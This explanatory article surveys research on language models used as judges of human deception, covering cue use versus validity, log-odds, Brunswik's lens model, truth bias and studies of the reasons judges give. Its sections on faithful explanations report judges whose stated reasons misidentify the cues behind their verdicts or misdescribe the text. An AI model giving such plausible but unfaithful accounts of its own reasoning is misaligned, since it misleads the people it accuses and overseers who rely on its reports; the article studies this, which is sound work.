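# How to test explanations of which cues language model judges use to detect deception

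## What does a language model do when it judges that someone is lying?

Deception detection means judging from someone's words or behaviour whether they are trying to mislead. Psychologists have long studied how people do this and found that they are mostly bad at it. For about 25 years, researchers have also built programs that do it from text alone. The newest of these are large language models, systems trained on huge collections of text to predict how a text continues. Anyone can paste a witness statement into one, ask whether the witness is lying, and get an answer with reasons. It is harder to determine which features of the statement produced the answer than whether the answer is right, because the model computes it from billions of numbers that nobody can directly interpret as reasons.

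A *judge* is a language model used to decide whether someone is being deceptive in a statement or conversation. Its label, "truthful" or "deceptive", is the *verdict*, and a verdict that names a speaker is an *accusation*. A *cue* is a feature of the language that could inform a verdict, such as hesitation, vagueness or detail. A cue can strongly affect verdicts even if it has little to do with actual lying, so researchers measure *cue use* (how much the cue changes the verdict) separately from *cue validity* (how strongly it is associated with actual lying).

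### Deception and factual error

Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker takes to be false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 289 reports, uses a similar definition. Philosophers often use "deceive" more strictly. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker has deceived someone only if that person holds a false belief as a result, whereas a lie is still a lie even if no one believes it. A judge with only a transcript usually cannot tell whether the listener was deceived, so it makes more sense to ask whether the speaker attempted to deceive.

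This definition does not require the statement to be false. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, thinks that his comrade is hiding with cousins and tells his guards that the man is in the cemetery. The man happens to be there, so Ibbieta lied even though his statement was true. Someone who sincerely but mistakenly reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. People can also deceive by saying something true. Suppose Mary went out with her ex last night. When her boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week, she answers truthfully that the ex has been ill for two weeks.

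For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had participants write arguments for a given statement and report what they themselves believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against its writer's belief, so even an argument for "The Earth revolves around the Sun" is deceptive when the writer thinks otherwise. This is difficult for a language model to judge because its training provides plenty of information about the Sun and none about the writer. The model can easily end up checking facts instead, in which case its verdict doesn't assess whether the writer is lying, even if the label is correct. Velutharambath and colleagues found signs of this in the models' rationales, which often substituted factual correctness for honesty.

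### Statements, interviews and accusations

Much of the research uses single statements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on two standard collections: 121 video clips of courtroom testimony with transcripts, and 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fabricated for pay. The truth labels in both have weaknesses. The courtroom labels come from trial outcomes, so a truthful defendant who was wrongly convicted is labeled a liar. Loconte and colleagues point out that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A program could therefore separate the two groups by the habits of each site's users, without detecting deceit.

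Interviews can contain cues that a lone statement cannot, such as an answer that sidesteps the interviewer's question. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, judge people in 12 studies. It judged more than three-quarters of those interrogated about cheating to be liars, but leaned towards "truthful" when people described their feelings about friends. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a university account of the same work, reports that the model also had to give a rationale, and that in one of the studies it was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. It therefore called about 80% of the honest people deceptive, almost the same share as of the liars. This is a reason for caution in attributing such a verdict to any particular phrase, since most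 people received it whether or not they were lying.

In a group conversation, the judge has to choose whom to accuse. Researchers mostly use the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, in which a small team of players who know one another's identity hide among an uninformed majority that tries to vote them out. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave game transcripts without the players' roles to GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model first released in 2023, and had it name the two mafia players. Ten players make 45 possible pairs, so a random guess gets both right about 2% of the time. Unlike a verdict on a hotel review, an accusation in this task depends on comparing players, so the model may accuse someone because of something he wrote or because everyone else looked more innocent.

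The truth labels are unreliable here too. Kao and colleagues define everything a mafia player says as a lie. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) study Chinese Werewolf games played by language models. They rightly avoid this definition, since a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. The five judges in their study guess a speaker's team from a single utterance, not whether the utterance is a lie. *WOLF* (2025) raises a related objection to earlier game benchmarks, which recorded who won and who was eliminated but did not label individual lies.

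### The verdict as a number

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose the prompt contains a witness statement and then asks for one word, "truthful" or "deceptive". The model might give "deceptive" a probability of 0.72 and "truthful" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other continuations. Researchers usually drop the remainder and rescale, which makes the verdict "deceptive" with probability 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. (If a label runs to several tokens, they multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens.)

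For measuring cues a different scale works better, the *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln( P(deceptive) / P(truthful) )

In the example the ratio is 0.72 / 0.18 = 4, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. The formula e^L / (1 + e^L) converts log-odds L back to a probability. For L = 1.4, this is about 4.06 / 5.06, which gives 0.80 again. Log-odds of zero mean the judge is undecided, and negative values favour "truthful". When each label is a single token, the log-odds are the difference between the two labels' raw scores before conversion into probabilities.

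The advantage of log-odds appears when a researcher edits the statement. Suppose deleting every "um" lowers the log-odds of "deceptive" by 1. If the judge started at 1.4, the probability of "deceptive" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If it started at 4, the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.95, even though the gap between the two labels' scores shrank by the same amount. The label stays the same in both cases, so a researcher who recorded only labels would conclude that the hesitations had no effect.

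The 0.80 describes the model's output, not the chance that the witness lied. A badly calibrated judge can produce 0.80 for people who are nearly all honest. Some commercial services return only text, without probabilities. A researcher can then ask the same question many times and count the verdicts, provided the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, is above zero. Kao and colleagues set theirs to zero to make the accusations repeatable, which leaves one answer per transcript and no measure of how close the model was to giving the opposite verdict.

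### Fine-tuned or prompted, verdict first or reasoning first

There are two common ways to turn a language model into a judge of deception. One is to *fine-tune* it, which means continuing its training on statements labelled as truths or lies until its outputs match the labels. Miah and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, with a few added layers that choose between the two labels. This kind of classifier doesn't write reasons for its choices. The other way is to *prompt* a general model, without further training, using an instruction and perhaps a few labelled examples. Loconte and colleagues found fine-tuned models a few percentage points more accurate than large, mostly prompted ones.

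The difference that matters more for explanations is where the cues come from. Fine-tuning teaches a judge to use whatever separates the labels in the training data, including quirks of the review site the data came from. A prompted judge relies on associations from its general training, which presumably include much folklore about how liars talk. The same word can therefore affect one judge's verdict and not the other's, so an explanation that is correct for one judge may be wrong for the other.

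Prompted judges also differ in the order of their output. A *verdict-first* judge writes the label and then a justification. A *reasoning-first* judge writes out its reasoning before the label, a format known as chain of thought. Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so reasons that follow a verdict cannot have caused it, though they may still describe its causes accurately. Reasons that precede a verdict can influence it, but in any given case the model might have produced the same label without them. The log-odds of a reasoning-first verdict also depend on the particular run of reasoning, so a second run on the same statement may give a different value.

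Asking a model for reasons can change its verdict, and so can the order in which it gives the two. Miah and colleagues, working with three models from 2024 (LLaMA 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o), found that asking for a justification after the label lowered performance on the courtroom transcripts, probably because the request appears in the prompt, before the model produces the label. Velutharambath and colleagues found that their models mostly answered "truthful" under plain prompting but shifted towards "deceptive" with chain of thought. Reasons collected from a reasoning-first run are therefore poor evidence about the verdict that the same model gives without reasoning. Some recent models also reason at length before their visible answer, so a judge that appears to give its verdict first may have reasoned beforehand.

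### Faithful, plausible and correct explanations

An explanation of a deception verdict can be good in three ways, and it can be good in any one of them without the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the first two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that led to the model's output. Deception verdicts need a third term because the judge is making a claim about a person. An explanation is *correct* if the evidence it cites is in the text and does show whether the speaker was deceiving.

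A classifier fine-tuned on hotel reviews might label an honest review deceptive because the review lacks a final full stop, which the paid writers in the training data often left out. An explanation that cites the missing full stop would be faithful, but few readers would find it convincing, and the missing full stop is not evidence that the reviewer lied.

Suppose a truthful witness is frightened of the courtroom, so she restarts her sentences and often says "um". A language model judge calls her deceptive and explains that her account was vague about times. Readers find this plausible because they expect liars to be vague. But adding the times doesn't change the log-odds of the verdict, while removing the hesitations reverses it. The explanation therefore misidentified the cue the judge used and wrongly supported the verdict that she was lying.

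An explanation that correctly identifies a sign of lying can also fail to describe why the judge reached its verdict. In a Mafia game, a player writes "we" where an innocent player would have written "they", because he was involved in the killing. The judge correctly accuses him and cites the pronoun, which other readers dismiss as a typo. But the judge accused him because most of the players had already voted for him. When those votes are removed from the transcript, the judge names somebody else.

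Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when people believe it reflects the model's reasoning, as a court might with software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. They also reject two tests of faithfulness. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility, and comparing explanations with the right answers fails because an explanation should be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. Deception researchers can therefore study what led a model to its verdict without knowing whether the witness lied, so the doubtful labels on courtroom clips and Mafia players do less harm. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they propose measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

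People accused of lying need explanations that name the cues the judge actually used. Miah and colleagues describe a truthful speaker whom a judge labelled deceptive after treating hesitation as a sign of lying. Someone in that position can respond that nervous people hesitate, but only if the explanation mentions the hesitation. A judge may also make this kind of error repeatedly about the same people. Speaking in a second language takes extra effort, and research reviewed by Velutharambath and colleagues suggests that this can make honest accounts simpler and less detailed, so that they resemble deceptive ones. A judge that treats simple language as a sign of lying would accuse such speakers more often than others. Readers could not detect this from the judge's overall accuracy, or from its stated reasons if those cited implausible stories instead.

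## Which cues could a judge rely on, and which of them mark lies?

Psychologists have studied more than 150 possible cues to lying. Many of the cues that appear in text come from four theories about how lying differs from telling the truth.

*Distancing* theories hold that liars try to dissociate themselves from what they are saying, so they should use fewer first-person pronouns and more third-person pronouns, which shift attention to other people. *Cognitive load* theories hold that inventing a story and keeping it consistent is harder than remembering one, so lies should be shorter and simpler. Lies should also contain fewer words that draw contrasts, such as "but" and "except", and more simple motion words, such as "walk" and "go", which are easy to fit into a story.

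*Reality monitoring* began as a theory of how people tell memories of real events from imagined ones. Real memories contain more sights, sounds, places and times, so truthful accounts should contain more of them. In the *verifiability approach*, liars stay vague and leave out names, places and times because they know an investigator could check them. Velutharambath and colleagues add information manipulation theory, in which liars break the norms of conversation by omitting things, going off topic or being ambiguous. In text, these violations mostly appear as vagueness and missing detail, which the other theories also predict.

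Most programs measure these cues by counting words. The standard tool is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which reports the percentage of a text's words in each category, such as anger or memory. *When lies are mostly truthful* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) uses 26 measures, some from LIWC and some from other software, to cover all four theories. The table lists the main measures.

| Theory | What lies should contain | How a program measures it |
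|---|---|---|
| Distancing | Fewer references to the speaker, more to others | Share of words like "I" and "we"; share of words like "you", "she" and "they" |
| Cognitive load | Fewer words, simpler sentences | Counts of words, sentences and syllables; readability formulas |
| Reality monitoring | Fewer sights, sounds, places and times | Share of words for perception, space, motion and time; average concreteness of the words |
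| Verifiable detail | Fewer details that someone could check | Number of different people, times, places and quantities named |

These measures are much cruder than the theories. The software that finds names counts "Tokyo" as a spatial detail even if the speaker never went there or nobody could check. The theories also make opposite predictions about some words. Motion words should be more common in lies according to cognitive load, but the reality monitoring score counts them as a sign of truth. The word "but" should be rarer in lies according to cognitive load, yet it belongs to a LIWC category that the reality monitoring score subtracts as a sign of imagination. A change in a judge's verdict when someone adds a "but" therefore doesn't show which theory the judge's behaviour fits. A language model may also respond to things no word list captures, such as whether a story makes sense.

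### The lens model

In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the *lens model* to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly, as when a doctor infers a cancer from symptoms. Cues stand between the judge and the fact, like a lens. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the fact, and a utilisation, which is its correlation with the judgment. Hartwig and Bond (2011) applied the model to lying in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

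With several cues, a researcher fits two regressions on the same list. One predicts from the cues who is lying, and the other predicts from the same cues whom the judge will call a liar. The lens model equation then breaks the judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judge's verdicts and actual lying.
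- R_e is the correlation between actual lying and the regression's prediction of it. It measures how much the cues reveal about lying. The e stands for environment.
- R_s is the correlation between the verdicts and the regression's prediction of them. It is high if the judge responds to the listed cues consistently. The s stands for subject, meaning the judge.
- G is the correlation between the two predictions. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the best predictor of lying would.
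- C is the correlation between the errors of the two regressions.

The equation follows from regressing lying and verdicts on the cues, with both scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Regression splits lying into a predicted part, with standard deviation R_e, and an error, with standard deviation √(1 − R_e²), and it splits verdicts in the same way. Regression errors do not correlate with the cues, so neither error correlates with either predicted part. The equation's two terms therefore come from the correlation between the predicted parts and the correlation between the errors.

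C matters when the researcher's list of cues is incomplete. Suppose a judge recognises lies by their implausibility, and the list contains only pronouns and word counts. Implausibility then contributes to both errors, and C is positive. The same happens if the judge uses an unlisted, accidental feature of the dataset, or combines the listed cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot represent.

Utilisation is a correlation, so it does not by itself show that a cue affects the verdict. If hesitant witnesses also tend to be vague, a judge that responds only to vagueness will appear to use hesitation. To measure how much a cue changes the verdict, a researcher has to change the cue and keep the rest of the text the same.

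### What people say they look for

When asked how they can tell that someone is lying, people usually say that liars look away. This was the most common answer in 51 of the 58 countries in one survey. People also mention fidgeting, shifting posture and stumbling over words. Hartwig and Bond tested whether these behaviours go with being judged a liar. They combined studies with 153 groups of speakers, 4,638 speakers in all, and correlated 66 cues with other people's judgments.

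Gaze aversion had a correlation of 0.28 with being judged deceptive, weaker than 30 of the other cues. Eye contact had a correlation of −0.15, weaker than the median strength of 0.25. Whether the speaker seemed competent had the strongest correlation. People were also more likely to disbelieve accounts that were implausible, lacked detail or seemed ambivalent, though they seldom give these reasons when asked.

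Hartwig and Bond took their data on which cues mark actual lies from an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues (2003), which covered 158 cues in 120 studies. DePaulo and colleagues had found that most behaviours have little or no relation to lying. Liars gave somewhat fewer details and told slightly less plausible and less logical stories, but they did not avert their gaze or fidget noticeably more. The table compares how some of the cues correlate with lying and with being judged a liar. A positive number means that liars, or people judged to be liars, showed more of the cue.

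| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Sensory information | −0.24 | −0.35 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Ambivalence | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| References to oneself | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Silent pauses | about 0 | 0.27 |
| "Ah" and similar sounds | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Gaze aversion | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

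Across the 57 cues with enough data on both judgments and lying, the cues' correlations with judgments of deception resemble their correlations with actual lying (r = 0.59). But the average strength is 0.25 for judgments and only 0.09 for lying, so people judge as if the cues were almost three times as informative as they are. The two correlations differed significantly for 22 cues, and the judgment correlation was larger for all 22. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down the judgment correlations to remove this general exaggeration, only arm movements still differed.

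They also estimated the terms of the lens model equation. R_e was 0.36, R_s was 0.63, and accuracy was 0.21. They had no data on C, so they set it to zero, which gives

G = 0.21 / (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93

On these figures, judges who weighted the cues perfectly (G = 1) would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they also applied the weights perfectly consistently (R_s = 1), they would reach 0.36, the highest accuracy any weighted sum of these cues could achieve. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people fail to catch liars mainly because lies produce only weak cues, and that people's intuitions about lying are more accurate than their explicit beliefs.

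The estimate of G is less secure than the rest because Hartwig and Bond could not compute it within any single study, so they inferred it from averages over different sets of studies. If C were between 0.02 and 0.06, as in research on other kinds of judgment, G would fall to between 0.86 and 0.73. Their claim that people rarely rely on the wrong cues also needs some qualification. Of the 22 cues whose relation to lying differed from their relation to judgments, eight had no significant relation to lying. For example, people who pause a lot are more likely to be disbelieved, but these data show no significant relation between pausing and lying.

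The surveys of stated cues asked people about liars in general, while the correlations used to identify actual cues came mostly from other people judging particular speakers. The gap between the two is therefore good evidence that popular beliefs about lying are a poor guide to how people judge, but weaker evidence that someone who has just called a witness a liar will give the wrong reason. With language models, researchers can test directly whether a judge gives the wrong reason, because they can collect the reasons and measure the cues on the same verdicts.

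Some people seem honest or dishonest whatever they say. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes another analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which people believed liars who seemed credible more often than truth-tellers who didn't. Hartwig and Bond found that a baby face alone had a correlation of −0.37 with being judged deceptive. A transcript doesn't show the speaker's face, and it includes pauses only if the transcriber noted them. But a language model judging the transcript may have learned people's expectations about pauses from text they wrote.

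### Cues in text are weak and unstable

Most of the studies that Hartwig and Bond used involved speakers whom the judges could see or hear. Judges who have only text have even fewer cues to use. Velutharambath and colleagues measured many features, including LIWC categories, readability and vocabulary, in seven datasets and correlated each feature with whether the writer was lying. Three of the datasets were their own DeFaBel collections of arguments, labelled by what the writers believed. In the first, with 1,031 German texts, writers reported their beliefs only after writing their arguments, which might already have changed their minds. For the other two, with 968 German and 804 English texts, writers picked a statement they strongly believed and then argued once for it and once against it.

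None of the features correlated significantly with lying in any of the three collections. Velutharambath and colleagues used a strict threshold to limit false alarms from testing so many features, so they could have missed very weak cues. They also suggest that the task may have hidden the signs of lying. The writers were promised a bonus if they persuaded someone, and a person who argues for a claim she rejects may write like any other debater. The result therefore applies to low-stakes persuasive writing and may not hold for a suspect's statement to the police.

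In the four comparison datasets, all in English, some cues did reach significance, but across all seven datasets the correlations ranged only from about −0.2 to 0.3. The cues also changed direction. In two collections of opinions on topics such as abortion, LIWC's "authenticity" score was higher for truthful texts, as its name would suggest. In a collection of short statements on any topic and another of people's plans for the coming week, it was higher for lies. A varied vocabulary is supposed to indicate truth, but in three of the four datasets it went with lying. (Part of the reason may be length, since longer texts repeat more words and honest writers in at least one of these datasets wrote more.)

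The cues are also weak when a lie is mostly true, as many real lies are. Loconte and Kleinberg had 1,042 people write an honest account of something that had happened to them, such as a car accident, and then a version altered to gain something, such as a larger damage claim. The writers marked the parts they had made up, which came to about a third of the words. Of 118 LIWC measures, the one that differed most overall was social words such as "argue" and "boyfriend", which were 0.26 standard deviations more common in the true versions. Some differences contradicted the theories. Words like "she" and "he" were more common in the truths, although distancing predicts the opposite, and words like "but" and "if" were slightly more common in the lies.

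The topic made a large difference. In accounts of a speeding fine, the gap in social words was 0.75 standard deviations, but only four kinds of event showed any significant LIWC differences. Loconte and Kleinberg's best classifier, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B (a Meta model from 2024), was right 64% of the time. An earlier model, fine-tuned on three other collections of lies, was about 79% accurate on those collections but only 56% accurate on these stories, presumably because it had learned cues that didn't work for them.

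The review by Loconte and colleagues estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Methods in which trained people score statements for detail and similar qualities reach about 70%, and interviews designed to make lying harder reach about 71%. Loconte and colleagues interpret these figures as a ceiling of 70–75% that 25 years of better software have not raised. Their searches ended in March 2025, so the review leaves out the most recent language models.

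Single cues do much worse. Earlier meta-analyses found that LIWC-style word counts separate lies from truths by 0.26 standard deviations and that verifiable details separate them by 0.49. Loconte and colleagues convert such a difference g into the accuracy of a judge who uses only that cue, with the formula

accuracy = Φ(g / 2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. This gives 55.2% for word counts and 59.7% for verifiable details.

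Some of the 74.4% accuracy may come from cues that have little to do with lying. Only about 12% of the reports used fully verifiable statements, and researchers tested only 24% of the models on an independent dataset. Testing on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on average. The review also describes studies in which models trained on one kind of lie did no better than chance on another.

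### Accuracy does not show which cues a judge used

Accurate verdicts don't show that a judge's explanations are faithful, because judges can reach the same accuracy with different cues. Suppose that vagueness and implausibility each have a correlation of 0.20 with lying and none with each other. If one judge goes entirely by vagueness and another entirely by implausibility, each judge's verdicts will also have a correlation of 0.20 with lying, so the two are equally accurate. But if both say that they noticed how vague the witness was, only the first judge's explanation is faithful.

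A judge can also do better than chance while relying mostly on a cue that means nothing. Suppose its score for each statement is

0.6 × vagueness + 0.8 × hesitation

with both cues measured in standard deviations, and hesitation unrelated both to lying and to vagueness. The cues predict lying with R_e = 0.20, all of it from vagueness. They determine the score completely, so R_s = 1 and the C term disappears. G is 0.6, because the best predictor would ignore hesitation. Accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.12. This judge is better than a coin toss, yet hesitation accounts for 64% of the variation in its scores (0.8²). Someone who knew only that vagueness is a valid cue and that the judge beats chance might conclude that it goes by vagueness, and would miss the cue that matters most to the people it accuses.

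Whether a cue is valid is therefore no evidence of whether a judge uses it. This is particularly important for prompted language models, because they haven't been trained on labelled lies and so haven't been pushed to drop the cues that don't work.

### Truth bias

*Truth bias* is a tendency to answer "truthful" regardless of the evidence. People and many language models have it. Velutharambath and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini) with a simple prompt that told them to give the author's intention more weight than factual accuracy. The models still called most of the deceptive texts truthful. When they answered "deceptive", they were often right, so they seem to have needed strong evidence to give that answer.

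Larger models were no less biased. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B leaned towards "truthful" under every prompt that Velutharambath and colleagues tried, and chain-of-thought prompts largely stopped causing the shift towards "deceptive" seen in smaller models. None of these changes improved detection much on the DeFaBel texts. Apart from one prompt that scored well because every text was labelled deceptive, the smaller models' best results were between 0.53 and 0.57 on the F1 score, an accuracy measure on which random guessing gets about 0.50.

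If most people in a dataset are honest, truth bias can look like skill at detecting lies. When 90% of the statements are true, a program that ignores every cue and always answers "truthful" is right 90% of the time. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when one label makes up 90% of a dataset, the average classifier is right only 83.6% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the more common label.

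Truth bias also makes it hard to see which cues a judge uses, because a cue can change the judge's log-odds of deception a lot without changing its verdict. Suppose a judge's log-odds for a set of statements follow a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. It calls a statement deceptive when the log-odds are above zero, which happens for about 0.1% of them. If a researcher makes every statement vaguer and this raises the log-odds by 1, the share of "deceptive" verdicts rises to about 2.3%, which a study of a hundred statements could easily miss. For an unbiased judge, with a mean of zero, the same change raises the share from 50% to 84%. Vagueness affects both judges' log-odds equally, but its effect looks about fifteen times as large for the unbiased judge when measured by counting verdicts.

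A bias towards "deceptive" has the same effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash called most interrogated people liars, so adding one more suspicious feature to their answers could have changed few of its verdicts. How often a cue changes verdicts therefore depends both on how much the judge uses the cue and on how close it already was to changing its answer, which confounds comparisons between two judges or between two prompts for the same judge. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem. If a service returns only labels, a researcher can look for statements on which repeated runs disagree, because the judge is close to changing its verdict on these.

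## What reasons do judges give for their verdicts?

The easiest way to get an explanation of a verdict is to ask the judge for its reasons. By doing this for hundreds of verdicts, researchers can count how often the judge names each cue, which is called *cue citation*. How well these counts indicate which cues the judge often uses depends on how the model came to write the reasons and how the researchers counted them.

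### Counting the cues that judges mention

Miah and colleagues counted the cues that LLaMA 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o cited. Besides the courtroom clips and hotel reviews, they used the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D), 320 videos in which people describe someone they like or dislike, truthfully in half of the videos and deceptively in the other half. The models read transcripts of the videos. The prompt asked for a one-word judgment followed by the reasoning.

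Miah and colleagues then looked for set words and phrases in the reasons. A reason counted as citing detail if it referred to "specific detail", and as citing justification if it contained "justify", "justifies" or "justification". The table gives the number of verdicts whose reasons cited each cue and, in brackets, the share of those verdicts that were correct.

| Cue cited | Texts | LLaMA 3.1 | Gemma 2 | GPT-4o |
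|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Courtroom | 29 (86%) | 25 (76%) | 26 (73%) |
| Detail | MU3D | 52 (58%) | 8 (75%) | 21 (62%) |
| Detail | Hotel reviews | 1,091 (65%) | 50 (69%) | 80 (59%) |
| Vagueness | Courtroom | 14 (79%) | 22 (64%) | 20 (80%) |
| Vagueness | MU3D | 16 (31%) | 9 (67%) | 2 (100%) |
| Vagueness | Hotel reviews | 117 (63%) | 24 (71%) | 9 (78%) |
| Hesitation | Courtroom | 25 (84%) | 12 (83%) | 3 (67%) |
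| Hesitation | MU3D | 28 (61%) | 4 (50%) | 1 (100%) |

A few of the published percentages don't match their counts (no whole number of reviews is 68.88% of 50), so they are only approximate. Many counts are also tiny. For example, GPT-4o's perfect score for vagueness comes from two transcripts.

LLaMA cited detail as a reason for its verdict on about twenty times as many hotel reviews as Gemma did, but detail probably doesn't affect LLaMA's verdicts twenty times as much. LLaMA may just use the phrase "specific details" more often, while Gemma writes that a review is "generic" or gives no examples, which a search for set phrases would miss.

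The same phrase can also support either verdict. Miah and colleagues examined 86 hotel reviews for which LLaMA had cited the amount of detail. It called 67 of them deceptive, saying they lacked detail, but 13 of those were genuine. It called the other 19 truthful, saying they were specific, but 7 of those were fake. They conclude that LLaMA relies too heavily on detail as a sign of truth.

LLaMA cited vagueness for 16 of the MU3D speakers and called all 16 deceptive, but 11 of them were telling the truth. One of the 11 explained that he and his friends had stopped seeing someone "just because the, that whole reason". LLaMA's stated reason was that he might have been withholding information. Miah and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble telling ordinary imprecision from evasion. They may be right, but 16 cases are weak evidence. Half of the speakers in the collection were lying, so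 coin tosses would get five or fewer out of 16 right about one time in ten.

The judges usually treated strong emotion as a sign of honesty, but not always. When a truthful speaker called her friend "the sweetest person I've met in the whole entire world", the judge described her superlatives as hyperbole, a possible sign of deception. When another speaker said that his ex-girlfriend hadn't turned up for a trip to a family wedding, the judge cited his lack of emotion and correctly called him deceptive. If both too much and too little emotion can count against a speaker, a judge can cite emotion to support almost any verdict.

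Some stated reasons are wrong about the text itself. One courtroom witness said "Um he advised me to take Tylenol" and then stumbled over the next few words. The judge wrote that there was "no indication of hesitation" and wrongly called the witness truthful. Miah and colleagues list this case as an example of a judge treating hesitation combined with detail as a sign of honesty, but the judge had denied any hesitation. The judge may have overlooked the "um", or the "um" may have made "deceptive" more likely without changing the verdict.

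### Factual accuracy in place of honesty

Velutharambath and colleagues grouped reasons by meaning instead of searching for phrases. Their simple prompt asked whether the author was lying, then asked for a "reason title" of a few words, followed by a longer explanation. They collected the titles that Mistral-7B gave for its wrong verdicts across their seven datasets. A small language model turned each title into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings. The researchers then read examples from each group, named the groups, and merged those that overlapped.

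When Mistral accused an honest writer of deception, the most common type of reason was "Misrepresentation of Facts or Science". In the English DeFaBel collection, this group contained 44 of the 72 false accusations, and "Misinformation" contained another 14. About four-fifths of the reasons were therefore about facts, even though the prompt put intention first.

The judge gave more varied reasons for believing deceptive writers. Of the 315 verdicts of this kind in the same collection, 44 fell into the two groups most clearly about factual accuracy. "Misunderstanding or Misrepresentation" had 69, "Truthful Intent" 68 and "Honest Tone with No Deception" 54. (The published table of counts seems to swap the two kinds of error, since it lists "Honest Tone" among the reasons for accusing people.) It is therefore clearer in the false accusations than in the missed deceptions that the judge substituted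 factual correctness for honesty.

Examples from Velutharambath and colleagues also raise doubts about what "accurate" means in the model's explanations. Mistral judged several arguments about camels separately. It described an argument that the humps hold fat, not water, as correct, and an argument that they store water as accurate. A judge that had checked the facts would have rejected one of them. The researchers say that the model tends to parrot the author's claims, so a confident tone may have mattered more than the facts. Comparing a judge's reasons across cases can therefore cast doubt on those reasons before anyone edits a text.

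Grouping by meaning catches paraphrases, but some groups don't correspond to any cue. "No deception detected", one of Mistral's titles, only repeats the verdict. The analysis also leaves out the correct verdicts. If Mistral cites factual accuracy just as often when it is right, that reason doesn't explain its errors.

### Explanations that people find convincing

In *To Tell The Truth*, an early study of GPT-4, Hazra and Majumder (2023) asked people to rate a judge's explanations. They transcribed 150 sessions of an American television game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and four panellists question them to find the real one. The real person must answer truthfully, but all three earn money when the panel is wrong, so even the real one has a motive to be evasive. Hazra and Majumder had language models pick the real contestant, so the models were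 choosing among three people rather than deciding whether a single statement was deceptive.

The best system used GPT-4 in two passes. The first pass labelled each exchange according to whether the answer fitted a sworn statement about the real person, and whether it was ambiguous, overconfident or a half-truth. The second pass read the labelled conversation and picked a contestant. The system was right in 59 sessions (39.3%). GPT-4 without the labels was right in 34.7%, and the panellists, who could also see and hear the contestants, were right in 41.3%. Random guessing would be right in a third of sessions on average, and would have about a 7% chance of getting 59 or more right, so the system may not have detected anything.

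Three raters compared the two-pass system's explanations with those of other models. At least two of the three preferred the two-pass system in 90% of the comparisons with GPT-4 without labels and in 97% of those with GPT-4 using chain of thought. Raters also scored how satisfactory the explanations were, but only for sessions in which both models had picked the right contestant, about 31 per comparison. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful.

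A judge may also cite a cue because the prompt mentioned it. In one session, GPT-4 wrote that generic, incomplete answers were characteristic of the real person "according to the hints". In another, it said that a contestant's specific address for his petrol station could be made up, and that a rival's generic answer could be true. This reverses the usual belief that detail is a sign of honesty. The reversal makes sense in a game where the real person is trying to be unhelpful, but counting these citations would partly measure what Hazra and Majumder put in the prompt.

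Removing one kind of label at a time came closer to measuring cue use. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 32% and 35%, and the largest drop, from removing the half-truth labels, was a difference of only about ten sessions. Even if that drop is real, it shows only that the half-truth labels affected the system's choices overall, not that any particular explanation named the right cue.

### Why a cited cue may not be a used one

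Miah et al. and Velutharambath et al. both analysed reasons that the judges wrote after giving the label, so the written reasons cannot have caused the verdicts. Miah et al. had tried asking for the reasons first, but this usually made the judges less accurate. On the courtroom transcripts, it lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 66% to 58% and Gemma's from 68% to 59%.

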